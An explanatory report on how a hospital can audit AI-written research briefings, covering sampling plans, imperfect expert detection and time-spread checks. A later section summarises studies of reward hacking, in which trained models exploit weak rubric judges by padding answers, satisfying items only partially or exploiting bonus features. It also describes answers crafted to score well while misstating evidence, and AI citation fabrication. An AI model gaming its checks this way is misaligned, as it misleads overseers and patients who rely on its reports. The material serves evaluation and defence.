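The committee should choose its plan before anyone starts reading. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed let auditors double the sample after a deviation and accept the control if they find no more. If the hospital does this after finding one false briefing among 59, the chance of accepting a month in which 5% of briefings are false rises from 4.8% to 5.6%. That added risk is worth accepting because the chance of rejecting a 1% month falls from 45% to 27%. But if staff discard the first sample and draw a new one, the chance of accepting a 5% month almost doubles, to 9.5%. Another firm usually doesn't extend its samples, because it expects to find more deviations.

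The nature of defects matters as well as their number. The PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether an error came from carelessness, a misunderstanding or fraud. One briefing that cites an invented trial would be a reason to check the rest of the month's briefings for others, even if the committee's plan allowed one failure.

### Defects that the expert misses

The formula so far assumes that the expert recognises every false briefing. If the expert catches only a share *d* of them, each briefing in the sample reveals a defect with probability *pd*, and the required number of clean results becomes

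*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *pd*)

| Detection rate | Clean results needed to support "less than 5% false" |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 59 |
| 75% | 79 |
| 50% | 119 |
| 20% | 299 |
| 10% | 598 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

In the last row, *pd* is zero, so the sample will always be clean, no matter how many briefings are false. This is true of the hospital's house-format item, even though it covers all 2,000 briefings.

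The detection rate is also an estimate. If the expert caught 15 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 75%, but the true rate could be as low as about 54%. A cautious hospital would use the lower figure and require 110 clean results.

An average detection rate can also hide a type of defect that the expert never catches. Suppose half of the false briefings overstate a study and half omit one, and an expert who opens only the cited studies catches every overstatement and no omissions. The detection rate is 50%, and 119 clean results seem to support the 5% claim, but they do so only while the two types stay equally common. If an update to the AI system doubles the omissions, the expert will still report clean results.

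False alarms affect the calculation in the opposite direction. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives the chance of a positive result, true or false, as *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *f* is the rate of false rejection. If the expert wrongly objects to 5% of sound briefings, a sample of 119 will produce about six objections even if every briefing is sound. Meletis and colleagues explain that veterinarians can usually ignore this problem because they investigate every positive result until they confirm or refute it. A second expert could do the same for the hospital's few objections.

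Other evidence can reduce the number of clean results an auditor needs. In its example, the PCAOB multiplies the chances that each safeguard misses a serious error. If the company's controls would miss it half the time and the auditor's other procedures 30% of the time, a sample with a 33% chance of missing it keeps the overall risk at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33, or 5%. At a tolerable error rate of 5%, that takes 22 items, compared with 59 if the auditor relied on the sample alone. This works only if the other safeguards can catch the error and miss different cases. The hospital's seven mechanical items never catch a false claim, so they don't reduce the number of briefings that must be read.

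### Random samples and hand-picked cases

Reading a random sample of briefings, rather than picking out the suspicious ones, makes it possible to estimate what share of all the briefings are false. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, allows auditors to choose items that look unusual or risky, but states that the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". If an expert picks 50 suspicious briefings and finds ten false, the false share among the other 1,950 could be 20% or zero. Finding none false among the 50 is also hard to interpret, because the expert may have the wrong idea of what is risky. The dressing briefing had a calm tone and a high score, so the expert probably wouldn't have picked it.

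Results from a random sample can be projected to all the month's briefings because each had a known chance of selection. The hospital should have a computer draw the sample at random from a complete list of those briefings. The auditing standards also permit *haphazard* selection, in which a person picks items without a deliberate pattern. Christensen and colleagues found that five of the six firms they surveyed allowed it, but they also cite evidence that auditors struggle to choose unbiased samples this way. A random draw from a database avoids that problem and takes seconds.

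Hand-picking is still a better way to find faults. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) simulated an AI system that did badly on chemistry questions, especially advanced ones. Methods that chose each new question based on earlier results detected this weakness substantially better than stratified samples planned in advance. The paper also warns that people may mistake a passed audit for evidence that the system is robust in general.

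The hospital can do both and keep the results separate. For example, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reviewed 100 random verdicts of an AI judge and recommended a separate review with extra borderline cases, because the failure rate was most sensitive to mistakes on those cases.

### Reading all of the gravest cases

A random sample of 59 out of 2,000 has a 3% chance of including any particular briefing. If one false briefing could kill a patient, a 97% chance of not reading it is unacceptable, even if the average briefing is good. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, describes a company that bought $2 million of buildings and equipment. Five purchases made up $1.6 million of the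 total, and 400 small ones made up the rest. The auditor examines all five large purchases, then considers whether to sample the 400.

The remaining items can go into groups, or *strata*, whose members have similar risks. Suppose the hospital's expert reads all 40 of the most serious briefings, 60 of the 360 others that recommend a change of treatment, and 60 of the 1,600 routine ones.

| Group | Briefings | Read | False | Projected false |
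|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gravest | 40 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Change of treatment | 360 | 60 | 3 | 18 |
| Routine | 1,600 | 60 | 1 | 27 |
| **All** | **2,000** | **160** | **6** | **47** |

The projected total is 47 false briefings, or 2.3% of the month's briefings. Dividing the six false briefings found by the 160 read would give 3.75%, which is too high because the expert read a larger share of the riskier groups. The PCAOB requires auditors to project errors for each group separately for this reason. It also tells them to compare the total with the tolerable amount and to allow for sampling error. One false briefing among 60 is compatible with a true rate of 7.7%, so the routine group could contain over 120 false briefings instead of the projected 27.

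### Sampling by consequence

Auditors can also select items with probability proportional to their value. Christensen and colleagues found that this method, *monetary unit sampling*, was the dominant statistical method for testing recorded amounts. The auditor treats an account as a list of single dollars, draws a sample of them, and examines the whole item each sampled dollar belongs to. A $10,000 invoice is then ten times as likely to be chosen as a $1,000 invoice.

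The hospital could use patients instead of dollars. Suppose the treatments in the 2,000 briefings affect 200,000 patients a year. Staff list the briefings with a running total of patients, start at a random patient among the first 2,000, and take every 2,000th patient after that. This gives 100 selections. A briefing that affects 5,000 patients is certain to be included, while one that affects 20 has a 1% chance.

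If the expert finds no false briefings, and would have recognised any that were there, the hospital can conclude that less than about 3% of the affected patients depend on a false briefing. The share of briefings that are false could be higher. For example, 250 false briefings about 20 patients each would make up one in eight of the briefings but cover only 2.5% of the patients.

The number of patients is also a crude measure of importance, because a wrong dose for 20 patients may do more harm than a wrong choice of bandage for 5,000. The committee could multiply the number of patients by a score for the worst likely harm. It should set these weights from the topic, before the AI system writes anything. If the weights came from the briefing, a briefing that understated its importance would be less likely to be read. Monetary sampling has the same weakness, since it hardly ever selects a $10,000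 debt that the books show as $10.

### Similar outputs

It is convenient to read briefings in groups, such as ten on wound care and then ten on heart valves. But briefings on one topic may all cite the same flawed study, in which case the second to tenth add little to what the expert learned from the first. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the usual correction, called the *design effect*. If the expert reads *m* outputs from each group, and *r* is the correlation between outputs in the same group, then

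effective sample size = number of outputs read / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 100 briefings count as about 27 independent ones. If all 100 are clean, they support an upper limit of roughly 10% on the share that are false, compared with 3% for 100 independent briefings.

If 10% of all briefings are false and the expert finds a false one, a correlation of 0.3 means that another briefing from the same group has a 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 37% chance of being false.

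Stevenson gives the example of a survey on whether households still use donated cooking stoves. With 75 households in each village and a correlation of 0.2 between households in the same village, the design effect is 15.8. The survey therefore has to cover 96 villages, and its 7,200 households provide about as much information as 450 chosen independently. Stevenson gives 0 to 0.05 as typical correlations for non-infectious diseases and calls values above 0.4 uncommon. AI outputs could easily be more strongly correlated than that, since one faulty instruction can affect every briefing written with it. Outputs from a single prompt may have a correlation close to 1.

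The hospital can fix this by spreading the sample across topics. One briefing from each of 59 topics gives *m* = 1 and needs no correction. A random draw from the whole month also needs no correction if the hospital only wants to know that month's defect rate. The correction matters when staff select whole groups or want to predict how the system will do on new topics.

Many attempts at one task still sample only one task. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero failure rates that AI developers reported. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, and Anthropic's counted tasks on which a model had 30 attempts. The paper cautions against treating either count as a number of independent trials. Similarly, a hundred clean runs on one briefing topic would show little about the next topic.

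### When to draw the sample

The 2,000 briefings are spread over 20 working days, about 100 a day. Suppose the AI system loses access to full studies on the tenth and eleventh days, and half of the 200 briefings it writes on those days are false. The hospital's expert has time to read 60 briefings a month and recognises every false one among them.

| How the expert spreads the 60 readings | Chance of finding the fault | Briefings released by then |
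|---|---:|---|
| All on the first working day | 0% | Fault never found |
| At random from the whole month, at the end | 96% | All 2,000 |
| Three a day, at random | 98.5% | At most 1,100 |

The PCAOB advises auditors to use a method that can select items from the entire period, and the last two plans both do. But the expert can find the fault while the hospital can still limit the damage only if she reads briefings every day. If staff also held each day's briefings until she had read that day's sample of three, they could usually stop the false ones before release.

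Shorter faults are harder to catch. Gruber and colleagues distinguish permanent faults in an analyser from transient ones, such as a clot in a pipette, which may be gone before staff run the next control. If the AI system loses access for an hour and writes six false briefings, a sample of three briefings from that day has only a 17% chance of including a false one. An automatic alarm for lost access would help much more here than a larger sample.

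When a fault lasts until it is caught, the damage can be measured by the number of false briefings it produces. If the expert reads one briefing in *s* and recognises a share *d* of the false ones, each false briefing has a *d*/*s* chance of being caught. The system will therefore write an average of *s*/*d* false briefings up to and including the first one the expert catches. Reading three in 100 with a detection rate of 75% gives 33.3/0.75, or about 44. A fault that makes fewer briefings false takes longer to produce 44 of them, but the average is the same. To halve that average, the hospital has to read twice as many briefings, because even an expert who missed nothing would only reduce it to about 33.

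Once the expert finds a fault, somebody has to work out when it began. Laboratories commonly do this by retesting patient samples backwards in batches of ten until a whole batch needs no correction. This works well when a fault affects most results. But if a fault makes only 5% of briefings false, a batch of ten will contain no false briefings 60% of the time, so the search will probably stop too early. The hospital would then do better to look up when the model, prompt or sources last changed.

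### A month with a model update

Suppose the committee wants to show that less than 5% of its briefings are false, and its expert catches 75% of false claims. The expert reads all 40 of the most serious briefings and needs 79 clean results from the other 1,960, or about four a day. At 20 minutes each, these roughly 120 briefings take about 40 hours a month. Lowering the tolerable rate to 1% would require 398 clean results and raise the total to 146 hours, nearly a full-time job. The committee might prefer to do this extra checking only in the groups where a false briefing does serious harm.

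On the eleventh working day, the supplier replaces the AI model. By then the expert has read 40 sampled briefings from the old model, and will read 40 from the new one. Even if all 80 are clean, each set of 40 supports an upper limit of only about 10% on its own model's error rate. Combining the sets would assume that both models have the same error rate, which nobody has checked. Gruber and colleagues likewise tell laboratories to establish a new control average after changing reagent batches.

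The hospital should therefore start a new sample when the model is updated. If the expert reads 16 briefings a day for the first week, the hospital will have 80 results for the new model after 500 briefings instead of after 2,000. This works only if the supplier announces its updates or the hospital records the model version with each briefing.

When the expert finishes, the committee should record more than "no errors found". *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* points out that a count is interpretable only together with its sampling rule, the behaviour it concerns and the definition of an error. The entry for the new model could read:

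> We read the most serious of the first 500 briefings in full and drew 80 of the others at random. An expert compared each main claim in the 80 with the study it cited and found none unsupported. In tests, this expert caught about 75% of unsupported claims. We did not check whether the briefings omitted relevant studies.

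## What happens to a check when systems are trained or selected to pass it

So far, the check has not influenced how the hospital's AI system writes its briefings. Suppose the supplier learns how the hospital reviews them. The supplier could have the system rewrite each rejected briefing until it passes, ship whichever version of the system passes most often, or train the system on the judge's scores. Each of these would raise the pass rate, even if the briefings became no more accurate.

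### Goodhart's and Campbell's observations

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described the problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Economists had found a stable statistical relation between interest rates and the amount of money people held. It broke down after policymakers began using it to control the money supply, and Goodhart concluded that such regularities tend to fail once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the popular paraphrase, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

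The psychologist Donald Campbell, who had worked with Fiske on convergent evidence, made a similar observation about social statistics in 1976. The more an indicator affects decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. His examples included school tests, which indicate what pupils know when teachers teach the subject normally, but lose much of that value when high scores become the goal.

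Selection can raise a check's score more than it raises quality, even when nobody cheats. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a briefing's accuracy and its polish, which are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation (SD). The top scorer among 100 briefings will on average be 1.8 SD above the mean in both accuracy and polish, so half of its lead in the score comes from polish. If polish has three times the standard deviation of accuracy, the top scorer will on average be only 0.8 SD above the mean in accuracy, and nine-tenths of its lead will come from polish. Choosing from more candidates widens the gap between score and accuracy further.

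Accuracy still rises in this example because adding polish doesn't reduce it. If polish and accuracy conflict, as when the judge prefers a confident claim to a properly hedged one, strong selection can make the briefings less accurate than before.

### Repeated attempts

If a defective briefing has a 20% chance of passing the check, five independent defective versions will all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At least one will therefore pass about 67% of the time.

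Suppose the system always gets the main claim wrong on 200 of the month's 2,000 topics and right on the rest, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound briefings. With one attempt per topic, 1,710 sound briefings and 40 false ones pass, so 2.3% of the passed briefings are false. With five attempts, nearly all 1,800 sound briefings and 134 false ones pass, which raises the false share to 6.9% with no change in the system or the judge.

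On most hard topics, the system would sometimes get the claim right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for this case. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *t* the share of correct attempts the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong ones it accepts. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the supplier delivers the first of up to *N* attempts that passes,

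chance of delivering a correct answer = (*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ]

With *p* at 10%, *t* at 95% and *f* at 20%, a single attempt delivers a correct briefing 9.5% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. As *N* grows, the chance of delivering a correct briefing approaches *a*/*s*, or 35%, and the chance of delivering a wrong one approaches 65%. More attempts can't raise the share of correct briefings above 35%, so exceeding it requires a better system or a better judge.

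These calculations assume that the judge's verdicts are independent, which they often aren't. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. If the hospital's judge always missed the same fifth of false claims and the system repeated its claim in every attempt, 20% of false claims would get through in five attempts instead of 67%. The true figure probably lies between the two, because rewriting a briefing can change the false claim to a kind that the judge misses.

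Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts re-examine mathematics answers that had passed an automatic check. The experts found 28% of the answers wrong when the model had needed two attempts to pass, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two AI judges also re-examined the answers, and found only 24% and 13% wrong in the five-to-eight group. Problems that take more attempts tend to be harder, and a pass is more likely to be luck on a hard problem.

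*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) also included the harm from wrong passes in simulations of models that retry until their code passes a set of tests. The benefit of further attempts soon shrank and could become negative, because the models solved the easy tasks in a few attempts and the hard ones that remained produced more wrong passes. The hospital should therefore ask the supplier to record the number of attempts behind each briefing, so that the expert can give priority to one that passed on the sixth attempt over one that passed on the first.

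### Training against a weak judge

Training makes selection much stronger, because the system learns from every score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied this with medical and science questions. *Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, a judge marked each one against a rubric written for that question, and training made the answers with above-average scores more likely.

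The score, or *reward*, is

(weights of desirable features present + weights of undesirable features absent) / sum of all weights

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the standard treatment, 3 for advising a visit to the doctor and 2 for not inventing a drug. An answer that meets every criterion except advising the visit scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model in each subject with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three still stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but the training did not use its scores. Any difference between the training judge's scores and the panel's therefore comes from how the judges applied the rubrics.

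Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the items that the training judge credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it, and weighted each item by its rubric weight.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel, medicine / science | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
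| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger models had the same problem. With the weak judge in medicine, models with twice and nearly five times as many parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Some of the rise may be an artifact of the measure, which counts only verdicts that have just changed. An unreliable judge changes some verdicts by chance. Once a model stops improving, it earns fewer deserved new credits, so the share of new credits that are wrong rises even if their number stays the same. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gives better evidence that the answers themselves got worse. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell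 to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to describe all 53,447 wrong credits and classify them by the kind of mistake the judge had made. The examples in this table are invented.

| The judge credited an item although the answer | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| satisfied only part of it | 36.0% | The item requires a dose and a duration, and the answer gives only the dose |
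| merely implied what it required | 34.6% | The item requires a warning about kidney damage, and the answer recommends blood tests without a reason |
| contained something similar or on the same topic | 29.4% | The item requires the statement that a study compared unlike wards, and the answer mentions that the study had limitations |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. A team could therefore test for these weaknesses before training by planting answers that satisfy only half of an item. Asking about one condition per item would remove many opportunities for the first kind of mistake.

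### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also examined the rubric itself, comparing answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original, untrained model. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. Leaving out ties, the panel's majority favored the trained model with the rubric and the original model without it on 304 of 432 questions.

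Without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| **Overall** | **4.91** | **3.89** |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. Items that check for content, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that check for the absence of something, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list ten facts that a good answer should contain, but they can't list every false statement that a bad one might make. A model scored this way gains by adding sentences, because each one might satisfy an item and is unlikely to lose points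 if it is false.

With training, the model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It satisfied 42.5% of the items about content, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the items about faults, down from 51.6%. Answers to the same question that satisfied more content items also tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that all this is correlation, and they did not test whether a different mix of items would have prevented this pattern.

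### Are judges without a rubric a fair standard?

The judges "without a rubric" still had instructions, and these favoured short answers. They had to count false claims, score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate, and rate conciseness separately. A trained model that writes nearly three times as much, with the same proportion of errors, is bound to do badly under those instructions. The comparison is therefore between a long rubric about content and a short one about accuracy and brevity.

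Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts on individual rubric items, and it agreed with them about as well as experts agree with each other. That doesn't show that the panel's overall preferences match those of doctors. On HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers grew less, the same judges preferred the original model much less often (on 57% of the questions without ties), and the average overall rating fell by only 0.24.

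The lower rating for factual correctness is harder to dismiss than the one for conciseness. The true claims in an answer don't help a patient who acts on a false one, so it is reasonable to count errors even when their proportion hasn't changed. The result is good evidence that the rubric left out something that matters. It is less certain how much worse the answers became overall. Doctors could judge that better by comparing the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

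### Later experiments

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem of an uncertain standard by building in the judge's bias themselves. They trained a small model on one judge's rubric score, which served as the measure of quality, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. Designers of checks look for proxies that go with quality, so they are likely to choose the kind of feature that the model found sooner.

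They also built an AI agent that searches a training log for the step at which hacking began, without seeing the two scores separately. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs, while two simpler monitors detected nothing in three of them. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

Many teams now have a model write the rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a dishonest answer can score well on such rubrics. Its tasks ask for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to say so. One task requires a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. One item in a model-written rubric for this task gave full marks for answering 0.0%. An answer with that figure scored 100 out of 100, and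 an honest one scored 36.

Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer designed to score highly, and another model scored it. The rubric failed if the answer scored at least as high as an honest one while making a claim that the evidence ruled out. Failure rates ranged from 8% for the best rubric writer to 26% for the worst. They also depended heavily on which model decided whether a claim was ruled out. On 45 of the hardest tasks, with the same rubrics, answers and scores, Claude Opus 5 found failures in 33.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 75.6%. The 8% to 26% range may therefore be too low, and such rates are hard to interpret without knowing which model judged the claims.

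Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, used the same kind of attack to improve rubrics before training. One model writes an answer that satisfies every rubric item but has a serious defect. For example, if a rubric only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, the model could write one that also places Paris in Asia. A separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric until the bad answer loses points. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

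On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best other method and 70.11% for rubrics without any repair. Accuracy was only 71.69% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of producing actual bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 items to 4.7 on one group of tests, so the gain came from better items. Three models trained on the repaired rubrics got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. These comparisons measure the quality of the trained models, and the evidence that the method reduces reward hacking is indirect. The method's advantage remained after the researchers corrected for length and formatting, which models often inflate to get a higher score from a judge.

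### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Using a stronger judge in training is the remedy with the most direct evidence. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the share of new credits that were wrong to between 15% and 28% and kept that share from rising. Overall quality, rated without the rubric, fell less than half as much as with a weaker judge in medicine, and about a fifth as much in science. But if the rubric is incomplete, a stronger judge will apply it more faithfully without supplying the missing items. A stronger judge also costs more. In another experiment, the judge reserved for evaluation cost 20 times as much as the one used in training.

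The obvious way to fix rubrics that reward only content is to add items that penalise faults, but none of these studies compared models trained with and without such items. The best evidence comes from Qin and colleagues, who turned their lists of permitted and forbidden claims into rubrics that gave no marks to an answer containing a forbidden claim. These rubrics failed on none of the 45 hardest tasks, while the model-written rubrics failed on 36% to 98% of them. The test was partly circular, because the verifier worked from the same lists. It also required someone to know in advance which claims were false. For the hospital, a penalty for unsupported claims will work only if the judge opens the studies, since a penalty that is never applied has no effect on training.

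Changing which rubric items are used during training makes any one of them less worth exploiting. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's items at every training step. They scored the answers with the training judge and with a stronger judge kept out of training. Under the full rubric, the two scores rose together at first, but then the stronger judge's score fell while the training judge's kept rising. Leaving out items improved the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 7 points in science and 3 in medicine. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of the items left out.

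Stopping training at the peak would have helped more than leaving out items, saving 17 points instead of 7. With the full rubric, that model peaked at 67.5 and averaged 50.4 late in training. But nobody can tell when to stop from the training judge's score. Yang, Guo and colleagues could see the peak because they had the second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no other judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers compute how much less probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Computing it requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which in the hospital's case only the supplier has.

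These researchers discovered the hacking by keeping a check out of training, though doing so doesn't prevent hacking. A check kept out of training also loses its independence if the supplier repeatedly uses it to choose between versions. If 5% of a version's briefings are false, it has about a 5% chance of passing a check that requires 59 sampled briefings with no defects. If the supplier can submit 20 such versions and keep whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The hospital should limit the number of submissions, draw a new sample for each, and report only the overall result, since the supplier could learn from detailed feedback what to optimise.

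### Telling improvement from gaming

Training against a check can still improve a model, because a good check rewards good work. In these experiments, the models usually learned something worthwhile before they learned to exploit the judge. Wang and colleagues' training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus. With a bonus for particular words, the score still rose to 44.4, though a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Mahmoud and colleagues' model also finished well above where it had started, even though its judge was weak.

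Mild selection can also help. Qin and colleagues had a model write five ordinary answers to each of 18 tasks, with no attempt to exploit the rubric, and kept the one that scored highest. In all 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the top-scoring answer was honest. Over all 18 tasks, 28% of the chosen answers made a claim that the evidence ruled out, compared with 44% for random choice. The sample is small, but the result fits the example of accuracy and polish, where choosing the top scorer also finds a more accurate briefing.

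A pass rate can rise because the outputs improved or because their errors became harder for the check to detect. Suppose the hospital's judge rejects 60% of false briefings and 5% of sound ones, and the supplier then trains its system on the judge's verdicts. The system may learn to write fewer false briefings, or it may write as many as before but word them so that the judge rejects only 10% of them.

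| | False briefings written | False ones the judge catches | Pass rate | False share of passed briefings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 10% | 60% | 89.5% | 4.5% |
| After real improvement | 3% | 60% | 93.4% | 1.3% |
| After gaming | 10% | 10% | 94.5% | 9.5% |

After training, the pass rates under real improvement and gaming differ by about one point, while the shares of false briefings differ sevenfold. An expert who reads 60 passed briefings and recognises every false one should expect to find about one after real improvement and about six after gaming. The hospital's monthly test with planted errors would not reveal the difference, because the judge would still catch 60% of the old errors. To reveal it, editors would have to plant new errors taken from the trained system's own briefings.

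The expert should repeat the reading at several points as the supplier continues training. A constant gap between the judge's scores and the expert's may only mean that one of them is stricter. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that a fixed bias can't make one score fall while the other rises. If both scores improve, the training is probably working. If the judge's scores keep rising after the expert's have levelled off, the supplier should go back to the version from before the scores diverged.

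## A review checklist redesigned step by step

The hospital's eight items describe what a tidy briefing looks like. To replace them, the committee first needs to know how AI-written research summaries go wrong, which several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured.

### What goes wrong in AI-written summaries

How often an AI cites a source that doesn't exist now depends mostly on the tool. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026), a test of advice about a childhood operation, two reviewers looked up every reference. They found all 47 from OpenEvidence, a search tool built for clinicians, but could not find 13 of DeepSeek's 39, which they counted as fabricated. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025, and 3% to 13% of their links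 had probably never existed. The share of dead links also varied by subject. On a second set of questions, it was 17.4% in healthcare and 4.0% in mathematics for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. Wu, Wu and colleagues (*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, 2025) put 800 medical questions to seven models and compared about 58,000 statements with their sources. Between 50% and 90% of the answers contained something the sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Newer models have the same problem, to very different degrees. When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of tool calls from 2 to 150, Claude Opus 4.6's share of supported citations fell from 80% to 58%, a much smaller drop than GPT-5.4's.

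Some unsupported claims are true claims with the wrong passage attached. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. When a judge searched the sections the model had already read, that share rose to 85.1%. A reviewer should therefore look further in the study before failing a claim.

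Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, measured whether AI systems represent the evidence fairly. They used 268 questions that recent Cochrane reviews answered. These reviews systematically summarise the research on a medical question, and many clinicians treat them as the best evidence available. A judge split each AI conclusion into single facts and compared them with the review. Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Systems often reversed a treatment's effect or misdescribed the quality of the evidence. OpenEvidence contradicted the review in 51% of its conclusions, although it could look the review up.

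One contradiction anywhere in a conclusion is a low threshold, and the contradiction may not affect any decision. The labels are also uncertain, since two doctors who classified a sample of the facts agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52). Models are improving, too. With the reviews blocked, the best of the eight systems in the main test scored 0.34 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.41. The reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95.

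Omission is at least as common. The systems Jung and colleagues tested left out 55% to 85% of the facts in the reviews' conclusions. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, came closest to the hospital's situation. In August 2025 they asked two AI research tools to update a 2021 German lymphoma guideline, then compared the proposals with the official revision that followed in October. Of 30 substantive changes, one tool entirely missed 17 and the other 18. Of the 26 publications the experts added, one tool cited three and the other cited one. The tools may have found other adequate sources, so the missed changes are better evidence of omission than the missed references. Both tools also tended to overstate the evidence, for example by calling modest effects "practice-changing".

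More recent tools still miss many articles, often because they can't access them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested how many of 102 known articles mentioning a particular weather pattern five tools could find. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. All the articles the tools named existed. With a university library login, one tool went from 42 articles to 82 and another from 15 to 79. Most of the 102 articles mention the pattern only in passing, and a reader could do without many of them. But without the login, each tool found only between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the pattern at length.

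None of these studies measured how often an error would change a decision. The committee can get that figure only by having experts read some of its own briefings. The 10% used below is invented, like all the hospital's other figures.

### From the decision to six items

The committee uses a briefing to decide whether to adopt a treatment, for which patients, and in place of what. Writing this down makes it possible to sort the known errors by whether learning of each one would change the committee's vote.

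One of Knauer and colleagues' tools kept swapping its sources' first and last authors. That would not change a vote as long as the reader can find the study. The tools also presented drugs approved only in the United States or Japan as standard treatment. This could matter a great deal, but the committee can leave it off the list if the hospital's pharmacy already checks the approval of every new drug. A reversed result, an unfair comparison or a missing trial would change the vote, and nobody else at the hospital looks for them.

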